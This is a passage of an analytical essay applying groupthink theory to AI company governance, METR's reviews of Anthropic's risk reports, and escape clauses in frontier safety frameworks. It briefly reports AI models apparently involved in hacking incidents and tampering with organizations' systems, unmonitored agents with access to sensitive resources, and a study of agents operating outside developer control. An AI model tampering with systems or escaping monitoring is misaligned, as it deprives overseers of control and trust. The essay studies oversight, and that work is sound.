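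The strength of the objections will depend partly on who is left to make them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Anthropic's arrangements are more elaborate. A special share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, choose a majority of the board. Public investors can decide almost nothing. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their controlling vote, it is divided the same way as the public shareholders' votes. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company.

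The trust could check the founders, since its directors could outvote the others on a decision to release a model. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who hold their own class of votes for certain matters, vote with them. If a board majority ever tried to stop a profitable model, the outcome might therefore depend on the staff. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board.

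Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. Its four sitting members are the head of a global health charity, the director of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who teaches at Harvard. On Janis's theory, people with such different training are less likely to share a blind spot, but that variety is a weakness if they have to rely on the founders to explain whether a model is dangerous.

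None of these arrangements addresses directive leadership, the antecedent of groupthink with the best laboratory support. In the experiments, directive leaders did harm by announcing their preference early, and the published rules cover only who makes the final decision. Nobody outside the meetings knows whether Altman, Dario Amodei or Hassabis hears the others before giving an opinion. Sutskever's testimony suggests that at least one OpenAI director once thought it unsafe to disagree with the chief executive without first having the votes.

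### Rivals, China and the cost of stopping alone

The companies' leaders talk openly about external threats. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, OpenAI wrote that America's lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards and argued that the United States should lead in creating them. Anthropic supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips and refuses to sell to companies based in China.

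Rivals at home are a more immediate worry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes AI that speeds up AI development as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals. The leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September. Anthropic commented afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

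These statements have the same flaw as the speeches Tetlock analyzed, because each was made for an audience. A company that wants export controls has reason to stress the Chinese threat, and a prospectus has to list risks. Still, two competitors and their regulators all describe the same race, and the people running it probably feel at least some of the pressure.

Janis thought threat was dangerous when a group also had little hope of finding a better solution than its leader's. The companies closely fit that description on one point. An executive who believes that only a company at the frontier can make AI safer has already ruled out slowing down alone, whatever the evidence about the next model. The same executives still have hopes for a joint slowdown. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked all the leading companies to accept embedded evaluators as a step toward verifiable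 limits on the pace of development, and OpenAI has proposed that every developer show its safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds. But a company's own advance commitment usually requires it to hold back alone, which is the option these executives have given up on.

### METR's judgment of Anthropic's estimates

Groupthink should make a company too optimistic about its own risks. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR has reviewed several of them, so outsiders can roughly test whether Anthropic is too optimistic.

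| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from AI automating research is very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from AI automating research is low | Agreed, but found it plausible that the models had passed an early warning threshold |

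In May, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

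*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, is the most critical. It was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, and did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right about the risk as of July, but they attributed this mainly to what the models could not yet do, rather than to the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

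METR had much more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The disagreement was about a warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic expected self-improving AI to start to be a concern once progress was twice as fast as it had been before AI sped it up. In August, Anthropic judged that this had not happened, but said it was less confident in that assessment.

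METR did not find the optimism about the size of the risk that Janis would predict. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the company more certain than its evidence allowed. The disputed warning line is closer to what Janis feared. In Liang's experiment, people treated a narrow miss as reassuring, and a company that judges whether it has crossed its own line has reason to see a narrow miss. However, METR thought a crossing was plausible but not certain, and agreed that catastrophe was unlikely either way. Three reviews of one company by one evaluator with ties to the industry are also limited evidence, and Anthropic invited the scrutiny.

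### Open disagreement

Some of the record contradicts the idea that these teams are closed and self-satisfied. Anthropic's August report raised the company's estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" because of the hacking incidents. Neither a shared illusion of invulnerability nor a mindguard would produce that change. The report also disclosed facts that embarrassed the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among its topics a production training run that had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior, and a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

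Amodei has argued with a critic in public. In October Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies' conduct, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its mission. One was a letter to Congress, later withdrawn, that attributed the hacking incidents to a configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's long reply. He conceded that the company could have handled some of these matters better, took responsibility for them and welcomed harsh criticism of companies as large as Anthropic. He also defended the company's basic strategy of staying at the frontier and showing rivals how to build AI responsibly. The exchange is some evidence against insulation, although Amodei still held that Anthropic has to stay in front.

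At OpenAI, dissenters have more often left the company. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Resigning is open dissent, but Janis would expect a group to become more uniform as doubters leave.

OpenAI has also stopped work to its own disadvantage. According to the summary of its post on shared standards, it paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. A leadership team that could see only reasons to continue would not have done that. The pause does not show whether the leaders were following a rule or judged it wise after the Hugging Face break-in.

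### What the safety frameworks bind

OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected breach internally. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a revision that reduced the number of capability levels and removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers.

The April 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar but looser provision, under which the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

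Groupthink is a reason to make commitments in advance, because leaders judge badly when a rival threatens them. Clauses that let a developer relax a commitment if a rival moves first return the decision to its leaders at exactly that moment. If the ferry directors had resolved never to sail with an engineer's warning unanswered unless the rival sailed first, the rule would not have bound them in the situation they wrote it for. OpenAI's conditions help only if someone other than the threatened team decides whether the company has met them.

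Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their rules as their models approached the limits. When OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, it planned to monitor models more closely and introduce safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It stressed that these steps were not simply a reaction to the break-in. These measures are tighter, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was loosening a rule to let a model through, but it does mean that the people whose model has reached the limit are in charge of redrafting that limit.

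Anthropic's change removed more of the original commitment. According to Calvin's list, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and he defended a separate "frontier compliance framework" the same way. In Calvin's account, that framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. The gap matters because Anthropic's staff already make heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than any it had on sale in August, according to SiliconANGLE. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that between February and August the company also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, along with its rules for reviewing and redacting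 the reports.

The duties that have grown are those to allow outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate outside their developers' control. All four companies took part, and the report is the main outside evidence on Google DeepMind's parent company. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. These commitments are voluntary, and an auditor hired by a company can advise it to stop a model but can't force it to.

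### Disputes nobody hears about, and rules broken on purpose

The public hears about a dispute when somebody is willing to lose a job, give testimony or publish a letter. A company produces no such stories if everyone is afraid to speak, or if leaders listen to objections and act on them. Counting scandals could therefore make a quarrelsome but fairly open company look worse than a silent one. OpenAI has had many more public disputes than Google DeepMind, but that is weak evidence about which leadership team hears more bad news.

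A broken or rewritten rule is also weak evidence of groupthink, because leaders may break it after careful thought. Suppose they expect their next model to do harm H, and stopping would cost them G. If there is a probability q that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, and a second such model would add no further harm, stopping prevents only part of the harm. It is worthwhile to them if

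(1 − q)H > G

With H = 100 and G = 20, they should stop when they put q at 0.5, because stopping would prevent 50 in harm and give up 20 in gains. They should continue when they put q at 0.9, because stopping would prevent only 10. A leadership team in which everyone spoke freely could conclude that it should continue, and it would then want the same escape clauses that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote.

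Groupthink could still distort q. "Someone else will build it anyway" is a convenient belief for people who want to build it, and a close-knit team could talk itself from 0.5 to 0.9 without new evidence. Before its own model was ready, a company could record its estimate of what rivals would do, and an outsider could later compare that with the estimate its leaders used to justify a release. Any difference would be useful evidence, as would a record of who objected and what the leaders answered. METR's reviewers have seen risk reports, survey results and test transcripts, but no one has published the minutes of a meeting at which an AI developer's leaders decided whether to go on.
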